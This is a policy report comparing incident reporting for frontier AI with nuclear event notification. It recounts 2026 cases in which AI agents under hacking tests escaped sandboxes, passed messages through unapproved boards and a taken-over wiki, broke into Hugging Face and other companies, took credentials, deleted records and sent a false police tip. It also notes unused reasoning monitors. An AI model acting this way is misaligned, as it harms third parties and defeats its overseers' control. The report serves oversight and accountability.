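# Serious-incident reporting for frontier AI and the nuclear notification model

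## What incident reporting is, and the AI incidents of 2026

Incident reporting means that the operators of a hazardous technology tell a public authority when something goes wrong with it. Operators of nuclear power stations have done this for decades under national rules, and a 1986 treaty, the Early Notification Convention, requires states to tell one another about nuclear accidents that may affect them. Lawmakers have begun to require similar reports from the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already contain a duty to report, and New York and Illinois will add theirs at the beginning of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

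In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into computers unrelated to their assigned tasks, mostly during tests. In some cases, the computers' owners didn't learn of it for months. No death or physical injury is known to have resulted. Whether a company must report an event under these laws depends on how much harm the event does, so small incidents like these show where the reporting thresholds lie.

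Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or departs from its permitted behaviour. Each law defines a narrower category, called a "serious incident" in the EU and a "critical safety incident" in the American states. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes AI incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, drawing on guidance that three US federal agencies published in October. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas what the agencies call a control incident originates in the AI system, which takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. The agencies count such an event even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider tricked the system into misbehaving.

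### Frontier models, agents and what governments cannot see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. On its own, it takes in text or images and produces text. It becomes an agent when a company connects it to software that lets it run programs, open web pages, fill in forms and send messages. The agent receives a task, takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, without a person approving each one. Anthropic estimates that the runs in which its models entered outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

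Most of the 2026 incidents began in a test of some kind. Before releasing a model, companies test, among other things, whether it can hack. In a typical exercise, the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". The exercise runs in a sandbox, a computer that is supposed to be cut off from the rest of the world. Testers usually switch off the filters used in the public version to see what the model can do without them. The agent being tested is therefore often the company's most capable and has the fewest safeguards, so the sandbox must be able to contain it.

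Governments want reports largely to learn what companies know about the technology and its risks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies know far more than governments do and may be reluctant to volunteer the events that would close the gap. They expect the gap to widen as developers internally use models more capable than any on sale. Real incidents also help settle disputes that argument alone does not, such as whether examples of models cheating in the laboratory are relevant outside it.

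Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model drove them, even though it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. Only OpenAI could identify the model, which it did five days later.

Members of the US Congress have had a similar experience. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar demanded information from Anthropic about its own incidents, and the company replied on the 24th. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that the reply had not fully answered: whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had announced were the only ones (there was a fourth), which models and which period its review had covered, and whether anyone had warned it beforehand.

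OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts when it was doubtful that any law required them to. Arnold and Llerena argue against relying on such goodwill, because under a voluntary system the companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than the ones that keep quiet. They also write that a useful report on the Hugging Face incident should say how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task put on the models, how long detection took, whether there had been similar events before, how soon the company told the victims, and on what terms it meant to restart testing. OpenAI later answered many of these questions, but it chose which ones to answer.

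### Five acts that go by the name of reporting

"Reporting" an incident can mean any of five things, and a company can do one of them promptly while neglecting the rest.

A notification is a quick first message telling the people affected, or an authority, that something has happened, so that they can protect themselves. It goes out before anyone knows the causes. Because speed matters most, the sender has to be free to get details wrong.

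An incident report is the fuller account that follows an initial notice, with causes and corrective measures. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, the law should require only a simple notice at first and the full report later. When one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, the company waited to notify the government until it had finished its internal investigation. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner.

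A severity rating is the level assigned to an event on a published scale. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. The AI companies graded their incidents in their own terms. OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot". Anthropic colour-coded its models' behaviour in each of three incidents, from green to red according to how worrying it was, and said the assessment was subjective.

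An investigation seeks to establish what happened and why. The company, the state, or outsiders the company lets in may conduct it, and the findings depend a good deal on who sets the scope and who can insist on seeing evidence.

Public disclosure means telling everyone. It can come before any of the other acts, as it did when Hugging Face published without knowing whose agents it had been fighting. It may also never happen, since an authority can keep a report confidential.

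### Near misses and precursors

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to Hoefer, the US agencies define a "control near-miss" slightly differently, as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The difference affects counts of incidents and near misses. An agent that leaves its sandbox but does no damage has caused both an incident and a near miss under the broad definition of an incident, while the agencies would count the event as only one or the other.

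A precursor is a near miss or minor incident that shares part of the causal chain of a possible larger accident, even if it is harmless itself. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a disused wiki with messages to each other. This seems harmless, but agents on separate tasks had found a way to pool information through a channel that nobody had approved, and in July the same behavior was central to the attack on Hugging Face. Hoefer argues that one strange event looks like an oddity, but a collection of reports can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

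### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had answered correctly before the incident. The agents had no direct internet access but could use an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents misused that service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. By 8 July they had set up a message board. On 10 July one of them found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, and from 11 July agents were running commands on the platform's servers, looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI later found that many of them already had the flag they needed, so the days of intrusion did not improve their scores. They had carried on because they misjudged how the test was graded.

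The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data and some credentials. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Agents also gained full administrator access to one research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

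The scale became clear only after an outside investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and some 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release; GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, had named both models without giving their shares. One should expect roughly this level of detail from a notification.

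The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's introduction as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and took no payment. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went and how well OpenAI investigated it. For those topics, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account, along with what Hugging Face could see.

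Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself in the week of 13 July. It had told law enforcement agencies by the 16th, when it disclosed the intrusion publicly. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The next day its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion, and by the 21st OpenAI had informed Hugging Face and disclosed the case publicly. OpenAI also reported it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but the date of that report is not public.

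There had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity took down the software service, and the security team opened an incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team's observations meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

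### The German wiki and RubyGems

Outside researchers uncovered two other OpenAI cases. In the first, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it, using the site to pass messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, the term for a model doing what its developers did not intend. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the company's leadership had known for weeks and that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm.

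Sources disagree on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but declined to say when. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report it. A late filing probably doesn't explain the contradiction, because TNW's article seems to be the earlier one: it describes a disclosure framework that OpenAI published on 16 September as still to come. The safest conclusion is that the Commission knew about the wiki but may not have received a formal report.

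RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

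### The Medicare statistics portal and Google's Gemini

An OpenAI agent also breached the portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The press had the story by 23 September. It is unclear what, if anything, the agent obtained.

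In a setting similar to Anthropic's case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public and, according to Fischer and Presta, did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It is not known when the three companies learnt of the hacking.

### Anthropic's models in outside systems

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and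 Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security firm, and the model took the firm's credentials and used them to gain further access. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

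The search had missed some runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. After replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with bias, favouring whatever interpretation let them continue. According to the September account, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, but the July report does not mention the deletion. Anyone who relied on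 the July report would have underestimated how serious the event was. Neither account mentions any notice to a public authority, though there may have been one.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's researchers had first deliberately given the model network access and disabled its safeguards. The institute found no escape from the sandbox and no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

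### The visa applications and the false police tip

The mildest case may be the hardest to classify. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic found the applications and told the government itself, but when it found them is unknown.

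In another test in July, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police through a website. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September. It told the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report it.

Both episodes were public by 9 October, when *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described the administration's response. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered Anthropic's report a day later. The headlines were harsher than the facts of the visa case. Moon's title does not fit a model submitting a public form, even if the submission was unwelcome.

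### How long each step took

In the table, the figures in brackets count from the day on which the developer discovered the event, where that day is known.

| Case | When it happened | Harm | Who discovered it, and when | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Limited private data and credentials taken | Hugging Face, week of 13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 or 21 July (1–2 days) | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told the AI Office, date unknown | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July (2 days) |
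| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring, over two months | Site taken over; no measurable harm shown | Outside researchers; date OpenAI learnt of it unknown | Unknown | Disputed; date unknown | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September (weeks after its leadership knew) |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | None confirmed; attempted exploitation disputed | Outside researchers; date OpenAI learnt of it unknown | Unknown | No formal EU report by 18 September | 11 September, by the researchers |
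| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | Unknown | Unauthorised access; extent unknown | OpenAI, date unknown | Australian government, date unknown (about a month) | The same notice | By 23 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, harmful package on 15 systems | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July (3 days) | Unknown | 30 July (6 days) |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | Unauthorised access; extent unknown | Anthropic, August | Done, date unknown | Unknown | September |
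| Anthropic: Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Unknown | None found | UK AI Security Institute, date unknown | Unknown | The tester was itself a government body | Reported 4 August |
| Google: Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unauthorised access; extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown (nearly two months) |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | Anthropic, date unknown | State Department, date unknown | The same notice | By 9 October |
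| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | July | False homicide tip | Anthropic, late September | 7 October (1–2 weeks) | The same notice | By 9 October |

Where the dates are known, the longest delay usually came before the developer discovered the incident. Anthropic told three organisations within three days of finding the break-ins, but the earliest break-in had happened about three months before, and the January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. In the Philadelphia case, roughly two months passed before detection and a week or two after it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the delay before discovery, and might even lengthen it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company whose duty arises only from its own risk assessments has a reason to assess less, and the same logic applies to searching old logs. TNW makes the related point about the wiki that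 a system fails if it relies on the developer noticing first and the developer does not notice.

The column for authorities has the most blanks. Some incidents may have been reported confidentially, so "unknown" there is not evidence that nobody told the authorities. The list also includes only incidents that became public. Outsiders revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases, and Google made its statement after a newspaper asked questions, so there are probably other incidents that remain undisclosed.

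Even the point of "discovery" is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The two-day figure for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case is counted from the security alert of 19 July. Counted from late May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet without permission, it would be about eight weeks.

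## How nuclear event notification works

Nuclear power has separate arrangements for telling the regulator, other governments, the public and other operators that something has gone wrong. Each has its own threshold, so an event can be reported to all four or only to the regulator.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | Legal status | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event reports | Plant operator tells the national regulator | Binding | The public, apart from sensitive details |
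| Early Notification Convention | State tells affected states and the IAEA | Binding on its parties | Governments; the sender can give details in confidence |
| INES rating | National official tells the public and other countries | Voluntary | The public, except for the form that explains the rating |
| International Reporting System | Regulators tell one another | Voluntary | Participating countries |
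| INPO and WANO | Operators tell one another | A condition of membership, not a law | Members |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters. It has a role in three of the five arrangements, but national regulators, not the IAEA, license and shut down power stations.

### From the plant to the national regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear power in the United States. Two of its rules divide reporting into a quick notification by telephone (10 CFR 50.72) and a written incident report (10 CFR 50.73).

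The telephone system is old. The NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, a rule from 1980, already relied on a dedicated line from each plant to the commission's operations centre, where a duty officer was available around the clock. The current deadlines depend on the type of event. They appear in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations:

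- **One hour** for a declared emergency. The operator calls state or local agencies first and the NRC immediately afterwards. The same limit applies if staff knowingly depart from the plant's technical specifications to protect the public. These specifications are the part of the licence that lists which safety equipment has to work and what to do when it doesn't.
- **Four hours** for, among other things, an unplanned reactor trip (a rapid shutdown by the protection system), a shutdown that the technical specifications require, or a safety matter on which the operator plans a news release.
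- **Eight hours** for, among other things, serious damage to a safety barrier, the loss of a large part of the control room's instruments, or a condition that could have stopped a safety system from shutting down the reactor, cooling it or containing its radioactive material.

Most of these events release no radioactive material. In an ordinary reactor trip, an instrument detects a reading outside its limits, the control rods drop into the core and the chain reaction stops. The operator still has to call within four hours, even though the safety system worked as designed and nobody was hurt.

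Some events are reportable even though no safety system had to act. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes a station with two reactors where staff ran a test on 9 October and forgot to reopen four valves. The closed valves blocked the pumps that spray water inside the containment building after an accident. One reactor restarted on 14 October and ran for 18 days with the spray unavailable, until a monthly check revealed the mistake. No pipe broke during that time, so the spray was never needed. Under US rules, the operator would probably have had to call the NRC within eight hours of finding the closed valves, and would almost certainly have had to file a written report as well, because the plant had been running outside its permitted limits.

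Two exceptions reduce the number of calls. Operators do not have to report a safety system that starts up as part of a planned test, but they must report a start-up that the test plan did not include. The eight-hour duty to report disabled safety functions does not cover the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have done its job. An AI equivalent would need the same distinction between planned and unplanned events during tests, since most of the 2026 incidents began in tests.

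As the rule is worded, the reporting clock for a non-emergency event starts when the event occurs, while the clock for an emergency starts when the operator declares it. The rule also covers events that staff discover up to three years after they occur, which the operator can call in only after learning of them.

If the NRC asks, the operator must keep the line open continuously after the first call. It must also immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of later assessments, and any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. Not knowing the cause is therefore no reason to delay a report, as OpenAI did with the Australian Medicare portal.

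eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the written account, called a Licensee Event Report, within 60 days of discovery. The report covers many of the events that require a call, and some that don't. For example, operators must file one when a single cause disables two independent sets of equipment in the same safety system. A shared cause can make backup equipment much less useful. Suppose that each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same faulty part can stop both, the figure may be closer to one in 100. Defence in depth relies on several safeguards being independent, and an operator may not learn that they aren't until something fails.

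The operator has to write the report so that a reader who knows nuclear plants, but not this one, can follow what happened. The required contents include:

- the state of the plant beforehand and the times of the main occurrences;
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and how staff discovered it;
- the manufacturer and model of each failed component, which lets other plants check whether they own the same part;
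- which other systems could have done the failed system's work;
- corrective measures, including any that make a repetition less likely;
- earlier similar events at the plant;
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

The NRC can require more information if an event is unusually complex. Its list of required contents partly overlaps with what Arnold and Llerena want in a report on the Hugging Face incident. Both include how the event was detected and whether similar events had happened before.

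According to NRC training material, the rules are meant to help with emergency response and to apply operating experience to how plants are run. The call mainly serves the emergency response. The written report arrives much too late for that, but its 60-day deadline leaves time to take a pump apart and find out why it failed.

The NRC sometimes loosens its reporting thresholds as well as tightening them. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced or removed reporting of events with little or no safety significance. In 2021 the commissioners told NRC staff to proceed with another revision, and the staff later proposed dropping certain non-emergency notices. As of July 2026 the rule still required the four-hour and eight-hour calls. The commission's newer licensing rules for commercial plants include a separate immediate-notification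 duty, set out in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

Other countries have their own deadlines and lists. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to ensure that operators report significant incidents to the regulator in good time. It leaves the details to each state because the parties committed to fundamental safety principles, not detailed standards.

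### From one state to another

A government that knows about an accident on its territory may not tell its neighbours. States adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It took effect a month later, once Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) lists 136 parties in its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, including four international organisations, among them the World Health Organization. Kyrgyzstan joined as recently as September 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

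Article 1 of the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) sets three conditions for reporting. The accident must involve one of the listed facilities or activities, radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could affect radiological safety in another state.

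The list of facilities includes fuel plants, waste sites, transport, radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and power sources in spacecraft. It also includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which on its face covers reactors in submarines.

The border condition is much narrower. A serious accident whose effects clearly stay within one country creates no duty under the treaty, and neither do the forgotten spray valves. Article 1 sets no threshold for the dose or the quantity released, so the state that has the accident must judge whether it could matter abroad, and may have reasons to judge optimistically. But the words "likely" and "may" mean that it cannot properly wait until a neighbour measures the fallout.

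Once the threshold is met, Article 2 requires the state to send two messages. It must first "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected. This notice gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state can notify the countries directly or through the IAEA. It must then "promptly" send the information that those countries need to limit the harm. The convention sets no deadline in hours for either message, whereas an American operator has one hour to report an emergency to the NRC.

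Article 5 lists what the second message should contain:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, whether "assumed or established", and how the accident may develop;
- the character of the release, including its quantity, composition and height as far as practicable;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- measurements from environmental monitoring;
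- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- how the release will probably behave over time.

A state need only supply the information it has at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. A neighbouring country can use the release height and wind forecast on the list to estimate where the material will land and decide whether to keep people indoors. Details such as the manufacturer of a failed valve, which are important in an American written report, would not help with either task. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

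Under Article 6, the notifying state should answer follow-up questions from affected countries promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Under Article 7, each party must name the authorities responsible for sending and receiving notifications, and a contact point available at all times, since working out whom to call can waste hours in an emergency. The IAEA maintains the list and also has a permanent contact point.

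The IAEA's main job under Article 4 is to pass on the notifications it receives. It must immediately inform the parties, its own member states, other countries that may be affected and the relevant international organisations, and give more detailed information to those that ask for it. The convention does not let it inspect the site, compel a state to notify, or issue a notification in that state's place. Under Article 8 it can also help non-nuclear countries plan radiation monitoring if they border a country that has a nuclear programme but has not joined the convention. Having their own detectors makes these countries less dependent on their neighbour to report an accident.

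Articles 9 and 10 allow for other agreements, including closer arrangements between neighbours. Enforcement under Article 11 is weak. Parties that disagree about the convention must first consult each other. If they have not settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both procedures when it joins. Thirteen signatories made such reservations in 1986, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China. These states must still notify others, but another country cannot bring them before a tribunal for failing to do so unless they consent. The convention contains no fines or other penalties.

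Nuclear weapons are not listed in Article 1, so accidents with them fall under Article 3, under which parties "may" notify others of accidents outside the main duty. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. China, for instance, promised in a note to the IAEA that November to voluntarily report other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. As a result, a state can be legally required to report an accident in a submarine's reactor but not one involving the warheads on board.

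States adopted a companion treaty, the Assistance Convention, on the same day. It sets out how a country can ask other states and the IAEA for help after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency. Each state that is asked decides whether it can help.

The Early Notification Convention requires governments to report an accident "forthwith", but they usually learn of it from the operator. The convention therefore relies on national reporting. If a plant's staff don't report an accident, or the regulator doesn't respond to their report, the government has no information to send.

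### Giving an event a severity rating

In 1990, experts convened by the IAEA and the NEA drew up INES to describe nuclear events to the public more simply than a list of isotopes could. They built on scales that France and Japan already used. The 2009 edition of the INES manual is still in use, and ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, refers to it in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*.

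Levels 1 to 3 are called incidents and Levels 4 to 7 accidents. In ascending order, the labels are anomaly, incident, serious incident, accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident. An event with no safety significance is at Level 0. (The label "serious incident" at Level 3 has no connection with the same words in the EU AI Act.)

The IAEA has national officials assess each event on three criteria, where they apply. The highest of the results becomes the rating.

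| Criterion | What counts | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| People and the environment | Radiation doses, or the amount of radioactive material released | 7 |
| Radiological barriers and control | Melted fuel, or contamination and high radiation inside a major facility | 5 |
| Defence in depth | Failure of safeguards, with no actual consequences | 3 |

The criterion for barriers exists because some bad accidents hurt nobody. One of the manual's worked examples matches the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though it does not name the plant. More than 10 per cent of the fuel melted, but the containment held, and the largest possible dose outside the site was only 0.8 millisieverts. The melted fuel puts the accident at Level 5, whereas it would have scored zero on doses and releases alone and at most Level 3 on its failed safeguards alone.

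The designers intended each step on the scale to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity. For large releases this is close to literal. An assessor converts each radioactive substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose, and adds the results:

$$E = \sum_i f_i A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the amount of substance $i$ released, in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second), and $f_i$ is its conversion factor, which is 1 for iodine-131, 40 for caesium-137 and 20 for strontium-90. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 is about 500 terabecquerels, between Levels 5 and 6 about 5,000, and between Levels 6 and 7 about 50,000.

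In another unnamed example, which matches the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in England, the fire released between 500 and 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and between 20 and 40 of caesium-137. The caesium figure is multiplied by 40, giving 800 to 1,600, so the total is between 1,300 and 2,300, which is Level 5. The same calculation for Chernobyl gives 5.4 million, over a hundred times the lower boundary of Level 7.

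For smaller events, the assessor considers individual doses and how many people received them. If the doses are too low to damage tissue directly, the rating goes up by one level when ten or more people receive them and by two levels at 100. The tenfold step between levels has no comparable numerical basis in defence in depth. Level 3 means that an accident was much closer than at Level 2, but no one has measured how much closer.

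#### Who assigns the rating, and when

The country where the event happened normally assigns the rating. A government-designated INES national officer posts the rating and a description of the event on a website the IAEA maintains. The officer also fills in a form showing how the rating was reached, which is available to other countries' officers but not to the public. More than 60 countries participated according to the manual, and almost 80 according to a later figure from the European Nuclear Society.

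The IAEA encourages countries to post events at Level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. When the facts are still unclear, the officer gives a provisional rating and explains any later change. The forgotten spray valves event was rated Level 1, so other countries would not normally have learned of it from such a post.

Participation in INES is voluntary, and posting an event on its website does not replace a notification under the Early Notification Convention. The IAEA advises governments not to base emergency decisions on the rating, because a small release may still call for action. It also advises against treating the extent of an evacuation as evidence of severity, because authorities sometimes evacuate as a precaution. It warns against using ratings to compare the safety of companies or countries, because reporting habits differ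 and serious events are too few to support a comparison. The scale covers only civil uses and excludes security events and malicious acts.

#### How a near miss reached Level 2

The defence-in-depth criterion matters most for near misses. For a reactor that is running, the rating begins with two questions. How often did the plant's designers expect the kind of challenge that occurred? And how much of the safety equipment meant to deal with it was working? A table then gives the basic rating:

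| Safety equipment | Expected challenge (more than once in 100 years) | Possible challenge (once in 100 to once in 10,000 years) | Unlikely challenge (rarer still) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The minimum the licence allows | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Below that, but adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Inadequate | 3 or higher | 3 or higher | 3 or higher |

The bottom row applies when an accident has already happened, and the accident's actual consequences may raise the rating. A second table, with mostly lower values, covers faults that staff discover before any challenge arises. The spray valves were rated Level 1 under this second table because only a large pipe break, an unlikely challenge, would have called for the spray, and another system could have performed much of the same function.

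One of the IAEA examples closely matches an event at the Forsmark power station in Sweden in July 2006. An electrical fault during a test cut the reactor off from the grid and raised the voltage inside the plant to about 120 per cent of normal. The surge knocked out two of the four battery-backed power supplies that control the switching, so two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect to the equipment they were meant to power. The control room lost many of its readings. The reactor shut down properly, and staff connected the affected equipment to another supply by hand about 20 minutes after the fault.

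An assessor would rate it as follows.

1. **Look for actual consequences.** There were none. No radioactive material escaped, nobody received a dose and the fuel was intact, so only defence in depth remains.
2. **Classify the challenge.** The reactor tripped. Trips happen fairly often in the life of a plant, so this belongs in the "expected" column.
3. **Classify the safety equipment.** Two of the four sets had no automatic power. The licence allowed the plant to run like that for a limited time, which puts the event in the second row.
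4. **Read off the basic rating.** The table offers Level 1 or 2. The assessors took the lower figure, because all the cooling systems were available once somebody switched the power by hand.
5. **Consider whether to add a level.** Assessors may raise the rating by one, and only one, for a common cause, poor procedures or a weak safety culture. Investigators found that the surge could easily have disabled all four power supplies. This common cause brings the rating to Level 2.
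6. **Rate the hidden weakness separately.** The event had revealed that a full loss of outside power, with a similar surge, could leave all four diesels running but disconnected. Staff would then have had about 40 minutes to connect them by hand. The assessors gave this weakness Level 1, without any increase, because they had already assumed that every power supply would fail.
7. **Take the highest result.** The final rating is Level 2.

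The rating depends on judgement at several steps. If the assessors had chosen the higher figure in step 4, the common cause might have raised the event to Level 3, although the IAEA reserves that level for cases in which one more failure would have caused an accident. In step 6, the assessors described the protection as "just adequate", for which the manual's guidance points to Level 2, but they chose Level 1. The reasons they gave are sensible, but another national officer could have reached a different rating from the same facts.

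The event was also rated well above zero, though it harmed nobody. An AI law limited to events that cause harm would not cover it. The Early Notification Convention would not have required a notification either, because no release was under way or likely by the time anyone could have sent one.

### Learning from other plants' events

An INES rating helps the public judge how serious an event is, but it gives engineers at similar plants very little to act on. To share more useful detail, the IAEA and the NEA run a separate system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which grew out of an NEA scheme from around 1980. A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, picks events with lessons for other countries and submits an analysis of what happened, why, and what the operator changed. The report may arrive months after the event, when the causes are clearer.

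Participation is voluntary. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to ensure that operators and regulators collect and analyse operating experience and share important lessons through existing channels, but it does not specify which events a country must submit. Only participants can read the full reports, while the public gets occasional summaries. The argument for this confidentiality is that engineers will describe embarrassing mistakes more frankly to colleagues than to newspapers. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a country leaves out its worst events, or whether anyone acted on the lessons.

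Operators have also built their own systems. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO gathers event reports from its members, looks for patterns and sends out recommendations. It also sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant. Among other things, these teams check whether the plant has acted on earlier recommendations, which INPO could not confirm from a database alone.

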